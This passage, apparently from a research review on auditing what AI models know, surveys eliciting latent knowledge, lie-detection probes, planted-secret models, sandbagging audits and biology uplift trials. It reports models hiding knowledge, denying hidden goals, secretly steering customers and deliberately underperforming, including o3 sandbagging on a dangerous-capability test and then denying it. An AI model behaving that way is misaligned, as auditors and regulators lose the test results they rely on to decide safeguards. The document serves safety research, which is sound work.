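METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One of the most urgent was to show which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for a copy that it had trained only to stop refusing. If that copy fails a question, refusal is unlikely to be the reason, so its results are more useful for an inventory than those of the fully retrained model. METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's account of its threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI mentioned internal criteria but didn't share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to meeting them.

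*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning as a condition of release. It recommends that developers also consider other changes, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, and reports that current safeguards typically fail across this range of changes. Developers still have to decide which attackers to imitate. OpenAI's review did not cover anyone with more resources than it had assumed, such as a biology company that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

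## Models that conceal what they know

A model can conceal what it knows by deliberately giving a wrong answer or falsely saying that it doesn't know. Its inventory then looks like that of a model without the knowledge, whereas an open refusal at least shows the auditor that the question went unanswered. The auditor therefore needs some way to tell whether a model that fails a question is hiding the answer or doesn't know it.

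### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, posed the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many plans for operating the vault's defences, predicts what the security camera would show under each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video people would approve of. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The AI must have worked this out internally to predict the video correctly.

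The natural solution is to train the AI to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. But developers can mark the answers only in cases simple enough for them to know the truth, and two very different systems would get full marks in those cases. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out. A "human simulator" reports what a person who watched the video would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sets out how each would answer:

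| Camera shows | Reality | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond in place | Diamond gone | "No" | "Yes" |

Both systems earn the same reward in training, so developers can't be sure which one they will get. If the people who mark the answers ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

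The Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions and awarded $70,000 for proposals from eight people. One idea was to reward systems whose answers vary more, because an honest system would give different answers in situations that look the same on camera. The center's counterexample was a system that gets this reward by varying its answers at random.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that if developers train a system only by giving feedback on its behaviour, no training strategy is certain to produce an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out that such training usually works, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the system's internal states.

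The vault was a thought experiment about future systems. Auditing today's models is easier in one respect, because experts can check any hazardous fact that a model states. But they can't check a model's statement that it doesn't know a fact, because even if they know the fact themselves, they can't see whether the model does. Training a model to be honest on questions that people can check doesn't guarantee that its "don't know" answers are true.

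### Searching for truth by its logic

One response is to look for what a model treats as true without relying on its answers or on human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed doing this with contrast-consistent search, which starts from the idea that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researchers turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both through the model and record its internal activity. They then adjust the two sets of recordings to remove the obvious difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No". Finally, they train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true. Ordinary probes learn from labeled answers, but this one learns only by making the following quantity as small as possible:

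loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Alone, it would allow the probe to assign 0.5 to everything. The second term prevents this by rewarding confidence, since it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it assigns 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

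Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before each new one. This didn't affect most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe could find right answers that a model had stopped giving.

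The method sorts answers into two groups but does not show which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose the labeling that gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some of the correct answers, though they also describe a way to choose without them in principle.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both terms of the loss perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" whenever a question contains the letter "z", and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, although it would have learned nothing about truth.

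The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, so the researchers tested this on film reviews. The probes were meant to tell whether each review was positive or negative. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many had learned to detect the added word instead, some perfectly. In a more realistic version, each text included an opinion of the review from someone called Alice, and the probes learned to detect her opinion.

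The method worked well on the same reviews without such additions, so the objection shows only that it finds whatever difference is most prominent in the model's activity. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to repair the method, says the original version implicitly assumes that truth is the most prominent difference left after the "Yes" and "No" endings have been accounted for. An auditor who doesn't know the right answers can't check this assumption. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods of this kind to have trouble separating what a model knows from what a character in the text would believe, which is the problem of the human simulator again.

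### Probes trained on known lies

Later researchers mostly went back to labeled examples and trained probes on statements that the model had good reason to treat as false. The largest such effort so far is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers collected about 163,000 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They then tested whether the resulting probes could detect lies that the text alone doesn't reveal.

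In one test, the researchers used eight models given extra training to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. A model without the goal could honestly give the same denial, so nobody could identify the lie by reading it. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, which would be 50% for guessing. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the models, and 81% and 83% on two others. Earlier probes had largely failed in this setting.

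The probe scored only 63% on the eighth model, which had a hidden goal of sandbagging on mathematics and is the most relevant to an audit. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working correctly, because the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw an example of its own behaviour. The score rose to 93% when the conversation included such an example. This defence is reasonable, but an auditor would not have an example until someone had discovered the sandbagging by other means.

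Another of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and behaved normally with users of a free version. When the researchers questioned it as a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials and 2% of its honest ones. The probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal when they questioned it as a free user. In that case, the model behaved as if it were a different character without that goal. The researchers conclude that probes can't yet support ambitious audits before release, because an auditor may never elicit the character that lies.

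The choice of training examples also limits what a probe can show. If a model answers truthfully in every example, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, and a probe could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained only on such examples scored near zero on deceptive conversations, so they were detecting the expected answer. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive conversations scored perfectly, but researchers can build such a mixture only if they have cases in which they already know the model is answering falsely.

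A probe trained to detect one kind of lie may not detect another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deception. For half of these kinds, the probe trained for that kind was not among the three best at detecting it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and reports that a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly in conversation. An auditor who trains a probe on harmless lies and applies it to a hazardous subject is relying on the probe to detect lies unlike those it was trained on.

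### Secrets that researchers planted

To compare ways of uncovering hidden knowledge, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three families of them by fine-tuning. Each model uses its secret but denies knowing it or declines to reveal it:

- A word-game model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word.
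- An instruction model receives a coded order along with each request, such as to reply in Polish. It follows the order but won't reveal what it is.
- A gender model gives advice suited to a man or to a woman, and denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. The gender models, for example, were much more accurate than the original model on questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender.

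The auditor in these tests was another language model, smaller than the one it was auditing. It received the type of secret to look for, a single exchange, and whatever a given method had uncovered. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and its score was the share of correct guesses. For the coded orders it had five guesses, and GPT-4 rated how close the best one came to the real order. The baseline was the score of an auditor given the exchange without the method's findings.

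Some methods needed only the model's input and output, and others used its internal activity. When the questions asked for the secret directly, the best input-output methods raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the instruction and gender models. The internal methods also beat the baseline for these models, but by less. Almost no method worked alone on the word-game model, though combinations did better.

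The internal methods did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little internal activity to detect. They were more useful in ordinary conversations, where the model was using what it knew. They were little or no help on the original models, which suggests that they were detecting the planted secrets.

These results are encouraging for outside auditors, who rarely have access to a model's internal states. But the auditor knew what type of secret to look for, and in the gender test had only two answers to choose from. Someone auditing for unknown hazardous knowledge would have neither advantage. Cywiński and colleagues also note that a longer conversation might have uncovered the secrets without any special method.

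### Secrets from ordinary training

Planted secrets may be easier to find than knowledge from pretraining. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of the model families only on material related to the secret, which left such strong traces that internal methods seemed unrealistically effective. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training. Each secret still came from one short round of fine-tuning, and they warn that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a network and harder to extract. In their unlearning experiments, Deeb and Roger also found that facts taught by fine-tuning behave differently from facts learned in pretraining.

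A more natural test comes from Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models often make false statements about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote 90 questions and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. They asked the censored models each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if a model's answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

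The smaller of their two main models gave 26% of the facts under ordinary questioning. After further training on general examples of honesty, unrelated to the censored subjects, it gave 73%. The training can't have taught the model these facts, so it must have had them already, and ordinary questioning had missed them.

No method eliminated false answers. The model may not have known the remaining 27% of the facts, may have left them out, or may still have been concealing them. An auditor would face the same uncertainty about anything missing from a list, even after a better method had extended it.

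The ranking of methods also changed. One type of method that had been among the best on planted secrets made the censored models less honest than they were under ordinary questioning. Planted secrets are useful for developing methods, but a method's success on them is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a real model.

Detecting lies was easier than recovering the missing facts. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, the censored model judged the answer's accuracy nearly as reliably as an uncensored model did. Hollinsworth and colleagues later used the same questions to test their probes, which separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 98% in every model except the smallest. But these methods judge statements the model has already made and don't supply the facts it left out.

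Censored models are closer to what a hazard audit would face than models with planted secrets are, because their developers suppressed knowledge that the models had picked up in pretraining. An important difference is that the developers trained these models to give false answers, so the models did not have to plan the concealment themselves. The researchers also chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully and excluded questions that the models always refused.

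### Evidence of sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, can hide skills as well as facts. It directly threatens safety audits because developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier research in which leading models followed instructions to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on some kinds of question and not on others. Researchers can also train models to sandbag, usually by making them underperform unless the prompt contains a hidden password. The researchers can then include the password to measure what the model can really do.

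Some models have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on tests where they had a reason to. Cywiński and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 did so on a fictional test of dangerous capabilities and denied it afterwards. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to test for sandbagging. A model answers data-analysis questions, sometimes with a note warning that one more correct answer will lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. If it does worse with the note, it is probably sandbagging. But the model is also instructed to underperform covertly, so a worse score doesn't show whether it was responding to the threat in the note or following the instruction.

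A model can underperform without having a motive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers could cause hidden underperformance by accident, perhaps through shallow unlearning or through training that removes open refusals but leaves a tendency to answer badly. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail safety tests. An auditor therefore has to consider the developer's conduct as well as the model's behavior.

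In principle, a score far below chance can expose sandbagging, and psychologists use this idea to detect people who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, and would score 10 or lower much less than once in a thousand attempts. A person who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested small language models instructed to underperform and found that they favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. A score near chance is therefore not evidence that a model is performing as well as it can.

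### Auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute, working with FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran the most direct test of whether auditors can detect sandbagging. In this study, by Taylor and colleagues, a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test unless a password was present. The other three did not sandbag, though some had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

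The teams first played a trial game with simple models, then a harder game in two phases. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

| Round | Sandbaggers caught | Honest models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
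| Harder game, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Harder game, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase of the harder game, the blue team judged only one of the five models fit for release, and that model was a sandbagger. The team also suspected honest models of sandbagging. One of these was a copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. The team put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, apparently because it expected a model of that apparent size to do better.

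Probes gave the best evidence in this phase. They correctly indicated deception in the sandbagger that the team missed, but they also reacted to harmless quirks in other models. The team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes in its review of the field that probe results vary between models and generalize poorly to other types of deception.

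Training worked better. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct worked example from a test, its performance on that test fully recovered. As in some of the unlearning experiments, so little training can't have supplied the answers. But the same training also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by ten percentage points on a difficult science exam, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on examples from other tests was less reliable.

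The blue team ran out of time before it could apply this training to every model and test. The researchers' later analysis suggests that if the team had done so, it would have caught the second sandbagger and probably cleared one of the honest models. They caution that success in hindsight is weak evidence of what a team would achieve without knowing the answers.

The games used only ten models and one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't support estimates of detection rates. The scoring rules also gave the blue team a reason to exaggerate its confidence. The test was probably harder in some ways than a real audit, because the red team was trying to win. It may also have been easier in other ways, since training may restore password-locked abilities more readily than those a model conceals for its own reasons.

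The distinction between removing sandbagging and detecting it helps a knowledge auditor, who mainly needs to find out what the model can do and doesn't have to prove that it was sandbagging. The researchers recommend that developers train models on correct examples from a test before relying on the results. For a hazardous subject, the auditor would need safe, correct examples and permission to train the model.

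### The effect on an audit

A verified claim that a model knows something remains valid even if the model sandbags (deliberately underperforms) elsewhere. A high score is also still a lower limit on what the model can do.

Absence claims are much more exposed. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some kind of knowledge, and that a model without the knowledge would always get a low score. Let *m* be the chance that a model with the knowledge would also get a low score. After a low score, the chance that the model has the knowledge is

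m ÷ (1 + m)

If poor questions are the only reason an audit might miss the knowledge, and *m* is 5%, the chance that the model has the knowledge is about 5%. If there is also a 20% chance that a model with the knowledge would sandbag successfully, *m* rises to 24% and that chance rises to about 19%. Even perfect questions would reduce it only to about 17%. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a model that sandbags on one is likely to sandbag on the rest. Auditors who claim that the knowledge is absent therefore need a separate argument that the model was not sandbagging.

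There is good evidence that current models rarely conceal what they know unless someone instructs, trains or pressures them to. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to use instructions, games and pressure to collect many of their examples because models rarely deceive spontaneously. Taylor and colleagues think that basic monitoring would probably catch today's models if they sandbagged. The sandbagging models in their own study did not need to reason in writing about when to underperform, which they think was probably a more cautious assumption than current models require. For an ordinary test of a model from a fully cooperative developer, it is reasonable to put the chance of sandbagging well below the 20% in the example.

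The reply is weaker for audits of hazardous knowledge. Researchers can count only the sandbagging they detect, and the auditing games suggest that they would miss some of it. A test of dangerous knowledge may also give a model the kind of motive that led o3 to underperform, since a high score can lead to restrictions on the model. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so good behaviour on harmless subjects doesn't show how they behave on dangerous ones.

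The rarity of spontaneous sandbagging is also weak evidence against underperformance that a developer caused, deliberately or through careless training. An auditor could check for this by examining the training record and training a copy of the model to do its best on the test. If the auditor can only question a commercial model from outside, both steps would require the developer's cooperation.

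## From listed facts to practical danger

An auditor with a complete and correct list of the facts a model knows still could not tell what a person could do with the model's help. Practical work takes procedures and skill as well as facts. A model can also supply facts that are not on the list, by working them out or looking them up. And many of the facts on the list would be easy to find without the model.

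### Facts, procedures and skill

Potters fire stoneware at roughly 1,200 to 1,300 °C, a fact that fits in the triple (stoneware, firing temperature, 1,200–1,300 °C). Triples could also name the steps for throwing a bowl on a wheel, but they would leave out the order of the steps, the signs that it is time for the next one, and what to do when a wall starts to sag. Full sentences, like those that Yang and colleagues collected, can describe such a procedure better. But a potter also feels when the clay is too wet, and few potters could describe that feeling well enough for a beginner to use.

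Researchers call this last kind tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) divides it into muscle memory, expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, and know-how shared across a team. Only muscle memory is almost impossible to write down. A model can pick up some expert judgement if a scientist once explained it in a forum post, and the Virology Capabilities Test measures roughly this kind of knowledge.

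The skills also differ in how long they take to learn. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques under supervision, or weeks alone. Learning to diagnose failures that no manual covers takes years.

Even knowledge that a model can state may not help it decide what to do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real drug discovery and genomics projects, up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next step, and compared each agent's choice with the laboratory's. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An inventory would have listed that knowledge without revealing the weakness. The test is small, though, and a laboratory's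 actual decision isn't always the only good one.

### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. The most direct way to measure it is to have people try the task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy and not known to cause disease.

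The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, the separate programs that block some dangerous answers. Neither group received instructions for the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

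| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks, the main outcome, was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). No single task showed a significant difference among all participants, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). The cell culture difference was significant among regular attenders, but this was one of many comparisons.

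Because only nine people completed the core tasks, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The ratio of the success rate with the models to the rate without them was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If they had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

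Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Most likely, the models of mid-2025 helped novices a little.

That was less than most people had expected. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had forecast that 27% of the group with models and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat because of the result.

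The models used in the study are now old. Participants began with OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them. A later analysis found that the models' mistakes also mattered. In one task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right method for joining them, which required no manual skill. By the original count, 56 people in the group with models requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to complete the task, which makes manual skill look like the main obstacle.

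Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks and conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). Many participants had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had combined pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. The models had often given bad advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

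This makes it likely that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much more. The 29 may have been more able than the other participants, and more than half of them still failed. The bad advice could not have been predicted from an inventory either, since choosing the pieces meant analysing genetic sequences that came with the task, not recalling stored facts.

### Trials on a screen

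Models of the same period helped novices far more when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with models. The paper says novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

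On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without models 5.1%. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. A test of the model alone can therefore overestimate what a beginner would get out of it today, though with practice beginners might get more out of it than a trial shows.

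The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also compares people with and without models. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The report also mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates for these studies, and people who consult a model more may be more persistent. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture.

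### Facts that nobody listed

A model can also reach conclusions that appear in no inventory and in no training document. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed this with harmless material. In one experiment, the researchers further trained a model solely on distances between known cities and one city identified only by a code. The model could then answer that the code stood for Paris, and use this to answer other questions about the city.

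One distance narrows the unknown city to a circle on the map. A second usually leaves two points where the circles cross, and a third normally determines which is right. The model identified the city even though the distances were scattered across its training examples and it did not write out any reasoning. Training on the examples sometimes worked where putting them in a prompt had failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

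Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of made-up chatbots but not on any of their conversations. When the model saw replies typical of one chatbot, it could infer which chatbot they came from. The paper also cites research in which models described habits they had acquired in fine-tuning, although the training examples showed the habits without describing them.

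These results weaken any argument that a fact must be absent from a model because no training document states it. Someone who searched the distance data for the coded city's name would have found nothing to remove. But the experiments were small puzzles with clear answers, and the researchers had supplied all the clues. Rebuilding a long technical method from fragments would be much harder.

An auditor can't check every possible inference by hand. A list of 10,000 statements contains about 50 million pairs, and some conclusions depend on more than two statements. Most pairs support no new conclusion, and the *LabBench* results suggest that models miss many conclusions that their knowledge would support. It is more practical to ask the model about the conclusions that would matter most, but somebody again has to think of them first.

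### Search tools and public information

Inventories cover only a model's weights, but many people use models that can search the web and read documents, so a model that lacks a fact may be able to look it up. AISI found that models with search tools could retrieve the records they needed for a biological design task from online databases, even when the instructions didn't identify the records or where to find them, though the models still struggled to complete the design.

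Tools can also substitute for expertise. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents can carry out the first steps of using specialist biology software, which could lower the expertise needed to use it. Some developers withhold details of their biological AI tools to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from public information. If they can, withholding details gives less protection.

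Removing a fact from a model's weights, or filtering it out of the training data, protects best when the fact is also hard to find elsewhere. A company that runs its own model can restrict what its search tool returns, but once it has published the weights, anyone can connect the model to their own search tool.

Public availability also weakens the link in the other direction, because a model adds little by stating a fact that anyone could quickly find. Uplift trials allow for this by giving the comparison group internet access. For a virology design problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is no real difference. The researchers suspect the paper had already supplied what the models would have contributed. The evidence is imperfect, since the models did not have the paper and sometimes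 refused to help, and the participants' instructions were missing a section by mistake.

An auditor could sort the entries in an inventory, and the gaps in it, roughly as follows:

| | Easy to find elsewhere | Hard to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **In the weights** | The fact itself adds little | The model may add a great deal |
| **Not in the weights** | A model with search can supply it | The model must infer it or get it from the user |

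The columns are matters of degree. A fact may be public but appear in an obscure journal under a term that a beginner would never search for, while a model can give that fact in seconds in answer to a plain question. "It's on the internet" is a weak defence of a model unless someone has checked how long a person with the relevant level of skill would take to find the fact and recognise its importance.

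### Whether knowledge tests overstate or understate the risk

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that risk assessments neglect laboratory skill, which people learn through hands-on mentorship rather than reading. The results from mid-2025 support this. According to METR, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet access to o3 and other leading models did not detectably change how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks. Scientists seem to have a similar experience. In a survey that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

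Greater uplift in laboratory skill would not raise the danger in proportion, because an attacker would need other things too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

The opposing case is that lack of skill is a weaker barrier than it seems, and that tests of stored knowledge miss some of the help a model can give. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle, but point out that many thousands of students learn basic laboratory skills every year from widely available training material. Before the current generation of models, Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had already partly weakened the tacit knowledge barrier. Models that interpret photographs may weaken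 it further by helping a beginner recognise a failed experiment. In the 2025 trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image.

For novices using the models of mid-2025, the evidence suggests that knowledge tests overstated the risk. This is much less clear for current models, which give better advice and can do more of the work themselves. An inventory could also be a better guide to the danger from trained biologists, who may lack only one fact, than from novices, who lack the skill to apply a correct list of facts. However, Hong and colleagues excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

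## What a certificate could state

An auditor eventually has to put a finding into words that a developer or regulator can rely on, and a small change of wording can greatly change how much evidence the finding needs. Suppose a distillery fears that a language model has learned the secret recipe for its liqueur. An auditor could certify any of four statements, listed here from weakest to strongest:

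| Statement | In the distillery's case | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The model states this fact | It gives the right weight of saffron per barrel | A recorded answer, produced without search tools, that the distillery confirms |
| This procedure found no item from this list | 5,000 questions drew out none of the recipe's 20 quantities | The list, the exact procedure, a count of refusals and the version of the model |
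| Nobody with the stated resources could obtain the items | A rival with the model's weights and $1 million couldn't get the recipe out of them | Attacks at least as strong as the rival's, and reasons to think that others would also fail |
| The model has no dangerous knowledge | It knows no company's trade secrets | A full list of trade secrets, and proof that the weights encode none of them |

One confirmed answer shows that the model states a fact, as long as the answer is too specific to be a lucky guess. If the question is about a liqueur's ingredients, "saffron" alone would prove little, because many liqueurs contain it.

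A certificate can accurately state that an auditor asked a model 5,000 questions and found no dangerous knowledge, even if the model contains a complete recipe for something dangerous. The model might have refused every question. Even if it answered them all, the result covers only the questions the auditor asked.

The claim about the rival does cover other people's questions, so it is much more useful to the distillery. To support it, the auditor has to specify the rival's skill, time, money and access, try retraining the model as well as questioning it, and argue that the model wasn't sandbagging. A training record that never mentions the recipe would help more than another 5,000 questions. The claim also needs an expiry date, because people keep finding better ways to draw knowledge out of models.

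An auditor could justify the last statement only for a very limited model, because nobody can write the list of things the auditor would have to check in a general-purpose model. A small model trained only on chess games would probably qualify.

### Inventories that accompany models

Many developers publish a model card with each release. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) says these cards explain a model's intended use, performance across groups and known limitations. They don't list what the model knows. In *Epistemic Twins*, Simon Razniewski and colleagues propose building large, readable approximations of a model's knowledge or beliefs. Giordano and colleagues report the argument that such inventories should eventually ship with models as a standard part of auditing, much like model cards.

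The best argument for the proposal is that outsiders could examine a model without first deciding what to look for. They could search the inventory with ordinary database software and follow up anything unexpected. A developer could also publish an inventory with each new version, and auditors could test more closely any subject on which the number of entries had suddenly grown. Any company that can afford to train a leading model could easily afford a crawl.

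The main objection is that an inventory is a lower bound on what a model holds, and Giordano, Razniewski and colleagues list this among their own tool's limitations. *Best demo award for GPTKB at ISWC*, from their university, TU Dresden, instead calls the first GPTKB a "largely complete" version of the model's factual knowledge. Evidence from repeated crawls supports the lower-bound view. Each of the three large crawls also ran only once, on one model, from one starting name and in one language.

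An inventory shipped with a model could support the claim that the model states a particular fact, once someone had checked the fact, or the claim that a search for listed items found none. The developer could make the inventory's gaps less misleading by publishing the number of runs, the languages used, the refusals, and the safeguards active during the crawl.

### Arguing that a model is unable to help

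Some developers now defend their decisions with safety cases, an idea borrowed from industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an inability argument, the developer contends that the model couldn't give enough help to cause the harm even if its safeguards failed. It is a version of the claim about the distillery's rival, and it usually proceeds as follows:

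1. The developer describes a route by which someone could use the model to cause harm.
2. It identifies a step on that route that the person couldn't complete without expert help.
3. It chooses test tasks that any model able to give this help would also be able to do.
4. It shows that the model fails these tasks, even when skilled people try to get the best out of it.
5. It allows a margin for better tools and methods that may appear after release.

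The argument depends on the tasks being necessary for the harm. Failing one necessary task, even an easy one, is enough to rule a model out, but passing shows only that the model can do that task. These tests work well for weak models and become less useful as models improve. When a model passes, the developer has to find a harder task that is still necessary, or stop claiming inability and argue instead that safeguards will prevent the harm.

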